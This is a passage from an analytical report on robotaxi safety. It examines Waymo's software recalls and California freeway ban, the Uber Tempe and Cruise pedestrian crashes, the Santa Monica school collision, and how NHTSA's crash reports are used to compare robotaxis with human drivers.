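A planner can assign each path a penalty by multiplying the chance of hitting an object by the object's damage score. Suppose a solid post scores 1 and a twig scores 0.01. A path certain to hit the post then has a penalty of 1, and the planner will look for another. If the software gives the post the twig's score, the penalty is only 0.01. A slightly better place to pull over may outweigh that, in which case the car drives into a post it has detected.

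The wrong score would have done no harm on most streets, where poles stand behind a kerb that the car avoids. This pole stood at road level, and Waymo's map had no hard edge between it and the driving surface. Waymo corrected both the score and the map. Correcting the score is probably more useful, because it also protects cars in badly mapped alleys and near poles installed after the map was made.

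The car had only minor damage and nobody was hurt. At 25 mph, the same misjudgement would have involved nearly ten times the energy.

### Gates and chains

NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), a letter acknowledging the recall over gates and chains, lists 1,212 affected units. This is smaller than Waymo's fleet at the time because the count excludes cars added after the fix.

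In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA describes gates and chains as "semi-stationary". They cause trouble because their position can change after Waymo maps an area. For example, a gate at the entrance to a car park may be open during mapping but closed when a robotaxi arrives. The stored map then shows a lane running through the closed gate, and the car has to detect from its sensors alone that the lane is blocked.

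A chain is also hard for lidar to detect. Suppose a lidar's scan lines are 0.2° apart. At 30 m, neighbouring lines are about 10 cm apart, so a taut horizontal chain 2 cm thick can hang between them. The gap narrows to 2 cm only at about 6 m. A car at 15 mph needs about 3 m to brake, so it can still stop, but only if it reacts quickly to a thin row of points that might equally come from a twig. Cameras may detect the chain sooner, at least in daylight.

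This geometric explanation is inferred from how lidar works, and Waymo's cars may have hit chains for other reasons. A car could fail to detect a chain, or detect it and classify it as harmless, as happened with the pole. Better sensors would help with detection but do little to prevent misclassification.

### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

A row of traffic cones is difficult for a robotaxi because it closes a lane but is mostly empty space. Each cone is bright and easy to detect and steer around, but the car can detect and avoid every cone and still drive into the work zone behind them.

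Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In its June 2026 recall report, the company listed 13 entries into freeway work zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The total was probably higher, because Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events".

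The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video in which a Bay Area couple describe a Waymo speeding through a work zone with police behind it. Slade's account fits Waymo's partial explanation that its software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Where lanes merge, the closed lane has no traffic, so a car avoiding the vehicles around it may steer into that lane.

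All 13 entries happened on three dates, and the seven cars in May may have driven into the same closure. Like the two cars that hit the pickup, they probably repeated one mistake. Counting the closures the software misread would be a better way to judge it than counting the cars that drove in, though each additional car is a new danger to the workers behind the cones.

News reports date this recall to either 12 or 17 June, and both dates come from official documents. NHTSA (2026) gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report, four days after the company's Safety Board decided on the recall. The first version NHTSA published has a submission date of 17 June, and an amended version followed on 2 July. All three documents list 3,871 vehicles. The similar figure of 3,791 is from the flooded-road recall.

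### What recall 26E035 changed

The June report described the remedy only in general terms, because Waymo had not yet installed it. According to the amended report, also on NHTSA's site, Waymo improved the software's recognition of freeway work zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one.

The reduction in speed is the most useful of these changes if the others fail. At 65 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 m to stop. At 35 mph it needs about 17 m, which gives a worker who steps out from behind a truck a much better chance. The car doesn't have to be certain that it is in a work zone to slow down, but it must at least detect a possible one.

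Waymo also changed its fleet operations, improving how it handles planned closures and giving remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that has entered a work zone. Advance notice should be a good remedy for what happened in Phoenix, because Waymo could have kept its cars off those ramps before they set out. It doesn't help when police close a lane after a crash or a crew puts out its cones an hour early.

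The update began on 16 June and reached the last vehicle on 29 June. Freeway driving started to resume on 25 June, before the update was complete, but Waymo may have limited freeway trips to cars that already had the new software.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo listed no further entries for the next 14 weeks. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the November recall filing as reporting at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three more cars then drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. Rivers dates these three incidents to 9 November.

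By then, Waymo had made three attempts at a remedy in seven months.

| Remedy | What Waymo changed | Next entries it listed |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 April | Awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Seven cars on 18 May |
| 16 to 29 June | Recognition, priorities, speed and operations | Eight events from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November | Exposure to closed lanes | Three cars on 9 November |

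A fix generalises if it also works in situations its engineers had not seen when they wrote it. The April changes evidently did not generalise well enough. They followed failures at ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and the next failures were at rows of cones in the Bay Area. The June changes were much broader and addressed both situations, and Waymo's engineers had 13 examples, a diagnosis and several weeks without freeway service to work on them. The autumn events are therefore stronger evidence that the problem is hard to fix.

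The June changes may still have helped a lot, even though the number of entries barely fell. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. As with the school buses, there is no public count of how many closures the cars handled correctly. If they met ten times as many closures in the autumn, the failure rate per closure had fallen by more than 90%. The spring total also covers a period when Waymo restricted freeway driving, so the cars' exposure may have been unusually low.

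The hardware had changed too. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a human. The autumn events involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Wilkins. Some of them may therefore have happened because the repair did not carry over fully to the new generation, rather than because the cars met a new kind of closure. Publishing the number of events for each generation would help to separate the two causes.

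Wilkins also quotes the California DMV as saying that cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but the link goes to Waymo's filing. If the phrase is Waymo's, its cars were still having trouble recognizing closed lanes, and recognition was the first thing its June update was supposed to improve.

The dates of the last few events are less certain. Kelety reports that, according to the DMV, three Waymos entered closed lanes on US Route 101 on 5 November. Waymo reported in its filing that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These could be separate events, since 5 November falls within the period of the earlier eight, or one of the dates could be wrong. The dates matter because only an event after 6 November is evidence against that day's update. If all three cars entered on 5 November, the update had not yet failed when Waymo stopped using freeways.

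### A closure made of patrol cars

On Friday 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard while debris was on the road. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, patrol cars slow the traffic behind them and then hold it until the road is clear.

According to Potter, a Waymo came up to the line of stopped traffic and tried to get round it. It edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and paused. Officers moved their cars to block it, one of them swerving into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to the queue. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the officers had to improvise.

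Two or three police cars and a line of waiting drivers formed the closure, with no row of cones. Software searching for free space may not have distinguished a gap between these vehicles from any other gap in slow traffic. A human driver understands that police cars side by side at the front of a stationary queue are there to stop everyone.

Waymo's June update improved the response to authorised emergency vehicles, but the amended filing limits the improvement to times "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". If the software applied that limit, the improvement would not have covered the traffic break on Interstate 280, which was for debris. Waymo has not confirmed this, but it would be a clear example of a repair that is too specific to the reported failure.

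The eight events in the filing run up to 6 November, so they may include this one. But the car did not get past the patrol cars, so Waymo may not have counted it.

### The ban and Waymo's answer

The DMV restricted Waymo on 11 November and announced the decision on 17 November. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports, so Waymo can't test empty cars on freeways either. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

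Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because Waymo's cars had kept entering active work zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The DMV was therefore judging Waymo's earlier fixes as well as the latest incidents, which seems the right approach when a company has already reported the same problem as fixed.

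Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

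Waymo says that the events were unusual, that none of those in the autumn entries led to a collision or injury, and that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It told Gizmodo that the November recalls were "standard steps" in its approach to safety. In June, according to Quartz (2026), it stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily, notified regulators and chosen to file a recall.

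Both recalls were "voluntary" in the sense that NHTSA did not order them. But once a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, federal law requires it to file a report. Waymo deserves credit for stopping freeway service the day after the May events, well before its engineers had finished a repair.

Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that the risk is low. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24% per entry. That calculation also assumes the entries were independent, but three of them involved cars at the same closure. The claim that the circumstances were unusual is also weak, because road crews close freeway lanes regularly. Waymo's overall crash record may be excellent, but it covers mostly ordinary driving and is little evidence of how its cars behave around people working on a freeway.

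### Keeping the car away from the problem

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November without a final remedy, which Claims Journal reports it was still developing. In the meantime, the company is keeping its cars off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain (ODD) but does not repair the software. This restriction is crude but dependable, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot misread a freeway closure. However, every trip that would have used a freeway now takes a slower route on city streets.

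In the flooded-road recall, as with the pole, the car detected the hazard but did not respond correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and carried on at reduced speed. Slowing down would have been correct for a large puddle, though, and a flat surface gives little indication of depth. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding, according to the recall report on NHTSA's site. These interim restrictions will work as long as Waymo can predict where the water will be, which is easier for a low-lying road in a storm than for a burst water main.

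### From freeways to city streets

The freeway recalls are relevant to city driving because the same cars drive on freeways and city streets, and city crews use the same cones. Software that has trouble recognizing that a row of cones closes a freeway lane may well have the same trouble on a city street. NHTSA's 2024 list of incidents includes a Waymo that drove in an unpaved area during roadworks, and a group of Waymos that blocked the road or stopped inside a coned area near a freeway on-ramp detour in San Francisco. A Waymo also drove into an oncoming lane beside roadworks in Phoenix in June 2024.

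The freeway figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a city, though. Slowing down or stopping on a freeway is dangerous because the traffic behind is moving fast, and Waymo blamed its software's handling of those hazards for at least some of the entries. On a 25 mph street, a car can stop for a few seconds at much less risk, so the conflict between avoiding a stop and staying out of a closed lane should arise less often. The June filing covers only freeway work zones, and neither it nor the accounts of the November filing include a count of errors at cones on city streets.

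The consequences also differ between freeways and two-way streets. A closed freeway lane normally runs in the same direction as the lanes beside it, so a car that enters it endangers workers but is unlikely to meet oncoming traffic. On a two-way street, crews often close one side and send traffic from both directions along the other, using cones or a worker with a sign to show whose turn it is. Speeds are lower there, but a robotaxi that misreads the arrangement can end up driving towards another car whose driver doesn't expect it.

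California's ban allowed Waymo's city service to continue. That was reasonable because all the evidence the DMV cited came from freeways, but the decision does not mean the DMV found that the cars handle cones properly elsewhere.

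## Crash investigations involving pedestrians and cyclists

A bystander's video shows where a robotaxi went, and a recall filing gives the company's explanation. After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes also match the car's record of what its software detected, predicted and planned with video and measurements from the scene. They can then estimate what would have happened if the car had braked earlier or driven more slowly.

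### A woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Although the car wasn't a taxi, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is probably the most detailed public account of how driving software can fail to respond correctly to a person in the road.

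The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 m away. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
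| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on its path |

Uber's software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, even though the sensors had detected the object's movement. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the forecast usually went back to "stationary". At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 5.6 m in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane.

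The software might have mispredicted her path even if it had kept her history. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a short history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, but she was walking across the lanes. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

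Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, Uber had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Anyone judging the system by that record could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

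### A second without emergency braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back emergency braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because it was worried about false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

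After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown because it was not designed to brake hard just to lessen an unavoidable impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her and travelling at 19.3 m/s when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph. If Uber had removed the delay but kept the software's limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. The company later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³.

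Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. In 17, the car missed her without having to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

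The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer in the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 m), almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian for crossing while impaired, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

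A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Similar software faults would be much more dangerous in a driverless robotaxi, which has nobody in the driver's seat to catch a mistake.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph, put two people in each, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, considered that a pedestrian might cross mid-block, and braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

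In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman from 88 m away and braked in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers had studied that crash more closely than any other. The simulation doesn't show how the software would handle a person in an equally unusual situation they had not studied.

In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to NHTSA. One of them, which NHTSA (2020) restated in its reply, was to require companies testing developmental systems to submit safety self-assessments. The assessments were voluntary at the time, and NHTSA did not approve or reject them. In 2021, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, a reporting rule. Regulators now learn of serious crashes sooner, but the order doesn't set a standard for how well a car must detect a pedestrian.

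Uber left the business of developing its own driverless cars at the end of 2020, when it sold the unit to Aurora.

### How Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. In notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, Luu writes that the car stopped, then moved off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

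The human driver caused the first impact, and the robotaxi had little time to avoid the second. But the robotaxi had already stopped before it moved again and dragged her, so the dragging was much easier to prevent.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Carrier Management reports that Exponent found the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. As a result, the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

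Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is the wrong response when somebody may be under the car. If a pedestrian disappears from the sensors just after an impact, the software should treat the person as still nearby until there is good evidence otherwise.

Tandon and colleagues mostly collect cases in which a robotaxi did harm by stopping or staying put, whereas Cruise's car did harm by moving. A rule that a car must not move after possible contact with a person until someone has checked around and under it would prevent many such injuries. It would also leave some cars blocking traffic after harmless bumps, but that seems an acceptable drawback. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

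### What Cruise told regulators

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the department did so partly because the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman.

According to Electrek, Cruise said it tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, but that connection problems meant only part of it got through. This may explain why officials didn't see the dragging, but not why nobody from Cruise described it to them.

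Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators and the media. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Exponent's technical analysis is public only in redacted form. These reports are therefore good evidence of Cruise's failings, because Cruise paid for findings that embarrassed it, but much weaker evidence that GM had no part in them.

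News coverage is an unreliable substitute for the reports. After reading five stories about the Quinn report, Luu suspected that four were written by people who had not read it. Accounts differ even on who commissioned the work. Cruise writes that it hired both firms, while Electrek and Carrier Management say GM did.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024, Cruise (2024) notified California's utilities commission that the Quinn report was public. Cruise had already offered to settle the commission's case against it.

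Cruise paid the commission $112,500. It also agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, after admitting that it had filed a false report. These penalties totaled only about $2.1 million, so the suspension and the loss of trust probably hurt Cruise far more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the car and a school camera. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It then turned left and drove north at 17 mph past five southbound cars queuing at a stop sign.

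The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth car, went round the front and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

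NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an early report, describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how predictable the danger was, because there is more reason to expect children to get out of a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time than to expect a child behind a single parked SUV.

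Police told Axios that the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). Where she crossed affects who had the right of way, but drivers near a school should expect some children to cross in the wrong place.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to a model that Waymo calls peer-reviewed but does not name. That model may be related to the response-time model that Waymo announced in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022).

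Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, whereas its car had slowed to 6 mph. Wessling (2026) notes in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that this is hard to verify because Waymo released no video. The claim is still plausible. If both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the car needs 3.6 m to slow to 6 mph and the human needs 1.3 m to slow to 14 mph. The human would therefore have started braking 2.3 m later, or about 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer that monitors every direction at once could easily react that much faster than an attentive person.

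The girl benefited substantially from the lower speed. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. An academic similarly said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that a faster car would have done far more harm.

But Waymo's comparison assumes that a human driver would also have been going 17 mph. Its figures therefore measure only the benefit of reacting quickly when a child appears, not of slowing down beforehand because one might. NHTSA is investigating, under PE26001, whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

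### What a lower speed would have done

Figures from Waymo allow a rough estimate of how much difference slowing down would have made. The table assumes that the girl appears at the same distance ahead of the car, that the robotaxi and the human driver brake equally hard, and that the human starts braking 0.3 seconds later.

| Speed before braking | Robotaxi's speed at contact | Attentive human's speed at contact |
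|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops before contact | About 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops before contact | About 6 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops before contact | About 2 mph |

At 15 mph, the robotaxi would have stopped in the same distance. Braking equally hard over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, so it lost at least 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking would have stopped a car travelling at anything below √253, or about 15.9 mph.

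On these assumptions, a human who had slowed to 13 mph would have hit the girl no harder than the Waymo did, despite reacting more slowly. At 12 mph, the human would have barely touched her. Driving 4 or 5 mph more slowly would therefore have reduced the impact about as much as the robotaxi's faster reactions did, and a robotaxi that had also driven that much more slowly would have missed her.

These estimates do not reconstruct the crash. If the Waymo had driven more slowly from the corner, it would have been in a different place when she ran out, and she might have crossed in front of it or run into its side. The calculation is more useful for judging a policy of slowing down beside such queues than for determining what would have happened that morning.

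Such a policy would add very little time to a trip. Five queuing cars take up perhaps 35 m of road, which a car passes in about 4.6 seconds at 17 mph and 6.5 seconds at 12 mph. A robotaxi can't crawl past every parked car in a city, but a two-second delay would be acceptable outside a school when children are arriving.

### Was the car speeding?

The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the Waymo was probably over the 15 mph limit moments earlier, since it was going 17 mph so soon after leaving the slower zone.

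That is possible, but the distances don't require it. Allowing 3.6 m for braking leaves about 8.6 m in which the car could have sped up. Speeding up from 15 to 17 mph over that distance takes only about 0.75 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has just turned a corner. The logs will show its speed at the boundary.

At 17 mph, the car was well below the speed limit where the collision happened, but a queue outside a school can make a legal speed unwise. The change in the limit is no reason to think that children were less likely to run into the road 40 feet farther on.

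NHTSA also asked how Waymo works out speed limits in school zones and how often each car had picked up or dropped off passengers in those zones, but Waymo's answers are redacted. The question about drop-offs is particularly relevant because the car had stopped in front of the school just before the collision. Even if the car could not generally recognise a school run, that stop was a reason for it to drive more carefully.

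The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report on the Austin school-bus case to take 12 to 24 months. On a similar schedule, the Santa Monica report would come out between early 2027 and early 2028.

### Cyclists behind trucks and beside doors

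Public investigations of robotaxi crashes with cyclists are much less detailed. In February 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a cyclist at a four-way stop in San Francisco, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the cyclist had been riding behind a large truck coming the other way, which hid the rider until the car had begun to cross. The car braked hard when the cyclist came into view.

As in Santa Monica, the company said its car reacted quickly to someone who had been out of sight. A careful driver knows that a truck can hide a bicycle, and can wait another second or two to see behind it. Without a public reconstruction, outsiders can't tell how much the Waymo could see when it moved off, or whether waiting would have prevented the crash.

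The label "involved in a crash" can be misleading, as an incident in Miami Beach in July 2026 shows. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA. The robotaxi had stopped after a passenger car pulled out from the opposite kerb. The car then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

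The title accurately describes a Waymo in a crash with a cyclist but suggests the wrong cause. If Waymo's account is correct, its car drove well. It had already stopped for another car whose next move was uncertain, so it didn't have to predict that a bicycle would slide towards it. The Cruise crash also began when another driver hit someone, but Cruise's car was still moving when the pedestrian landed in front of it.

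A stopped robotaxi can also injure a cyclist when a passenger opens a door. In June 2025, a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger had opened a door into her path from a car that had stopped where it shouldn't have. A cyclist riding at 15 mph (6.7 m/s) who takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop. If the door opens 5 m ahead, even an alert rider has no time to brake.

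Waymo's cars can warn passengers that a cyclist is approaching, but a passenger may ignore the warning or open the door before it sounds. Choosing a better place to stop would prevent more of these crashes. If the car pulls up tight against the kerb with no bike lane on that side, a passenger who gets out on the kerb side can't open a door into a cyclist's path. The passenger may have to walk further, however. The planner therefore has to give some weight to the possibility that a cyclist will arrive, just as the planner in San Francisco had to leave room for a crowd of unicycle and scooter riders it could already detect.

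### Counting who stops at a crosswalk

Most failures to yield to pedestrians never lead to a crash investigation, because the pedestrian waits or steps back. Systematic observation could show how often these failures happen, but little has been done. At the end of 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymos failed to stop for him about seven times out of ten when he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

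Ten attempts are enough to show that the behaviour was not a freak event at that crosswalk, but far too few to estimate a rate for the fleet. Even if every attempt was independent, seven failures in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Fowler also tested only one place, knew what he was looking for, and had no equally careful count of human drivers at the same crosswalk, many of whom don't stop either.

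A better study would film hundreds of crossings at several crosswalks and record the approaching car's speed and distance when the pedestrian showed that they intended to cross. Reviewers could then exclude cars that were too close to stop comfortably, and judge robotaxis and human drivers by the same rule. The study should also record whether the pedestrian had to wait or step back, since a car may avoid a collision only because the pedestrian gave way.

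## Crash reports and comparisons with human drivers

Crash investigations explain single events, but comparing a whole fleet with human drivers requires counts of crashes and miles driven. In the United States, the crash counts come mostly from companies' reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order. In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with automated driving.

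### What a company must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and lasts three years from the date of issue. It applies to crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The 30-second window prevents a company from avoiding a report by handing control to a human just before impact.

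| Deadline | Robotaxi crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a person taken to hospital, a vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployment or a vehicle towed away |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, or with less if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

Until June 2025, companies had to report any robotaxi crash that damaged property, however minor the damage. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, they no longer have to report, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences such as a hospital visit or a tow.

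No later amendment appears to have replaced this version. In May 2026, NHTSA asked in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* for federal approval to reinstate the collection of reports for three years, "with modifications". The previous September, the agency had restored the zip code of the crash, which the amended form left out.

A robotaxi that drives against traffic and hits nothing usually leaves no record under this order, which defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An encounter like the one in Tempe in August 2024, when an oncoming driver moved aside, is not a crash by this definition. If that driver had swerved into a parked car and badly damaged it, Waymo would have had to report the crash even though its own car touched nothing, because the order covers crashes to which a robotaxi contributed or allegedly contributed.

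Since the amendment, even some collisions in an opposing lane fall outside the order. Suppose a robotaxi stops in that lane and an oncoming car scrapes it, causing $800 of damage. If nobody goes to hospital and both cars can drive away, the company no longer has to report the crash, because the other car hit the robotaxi.

California has collected its own reports for longer. Since 2014, companies testing these cars in the state have had to submit Form OL316 for any crash that causes injury or any amount of property damage, so they would have to report the $800 scrape if the robotaxi was being tested. The state now also requires reports of immobilised cars. These could include a robotaxi that gets stuck facing traffic, but probably not one that drives on the wrong side for a block and then turns onto another street.

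The state's disengagement reports count how often a test driver took over or the system gave up control. They are a bad way to rank companies because a cautious test driver who takes over early makes the software look worse, easy roads make it look better, and a driverless car has nobody aboard to take over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such official reports, including those under the federal order, are useful for monitoring but cannot be used to compare risk without information on how far the cars drove and in what conditions.

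### Duplicates and redactions

Counting every federal record as a separate crash gives too high a total. Cruise and General Motors, for example, both filed a report for each Cruise incident. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found only 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of those incidents were not actual crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a human was driving.

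The most informative part of a report is usually the narrative, which the company writes. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality only for the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Parashar and Fan (2026) had to discard 384 of 2,295 crash records because of redactions when they turned the records into test scenarios for *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*. The redactions matter a lot for lane errors, because the narrative is where a company would naturally explain which car was on the wrong side and why.

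### Sorting the narratives by crash type

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort federal crash narratives into the standard types that NHTSA uses for police-reported crashes. Of the 2,450 incidents, 828 occurred from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of human crashes was available. Companies report many minor collisions that human drivers would not report to the police, so Jang compared only the more serious incidents, using several definitions of "serious", and accepted a difference only if it held under every definition.

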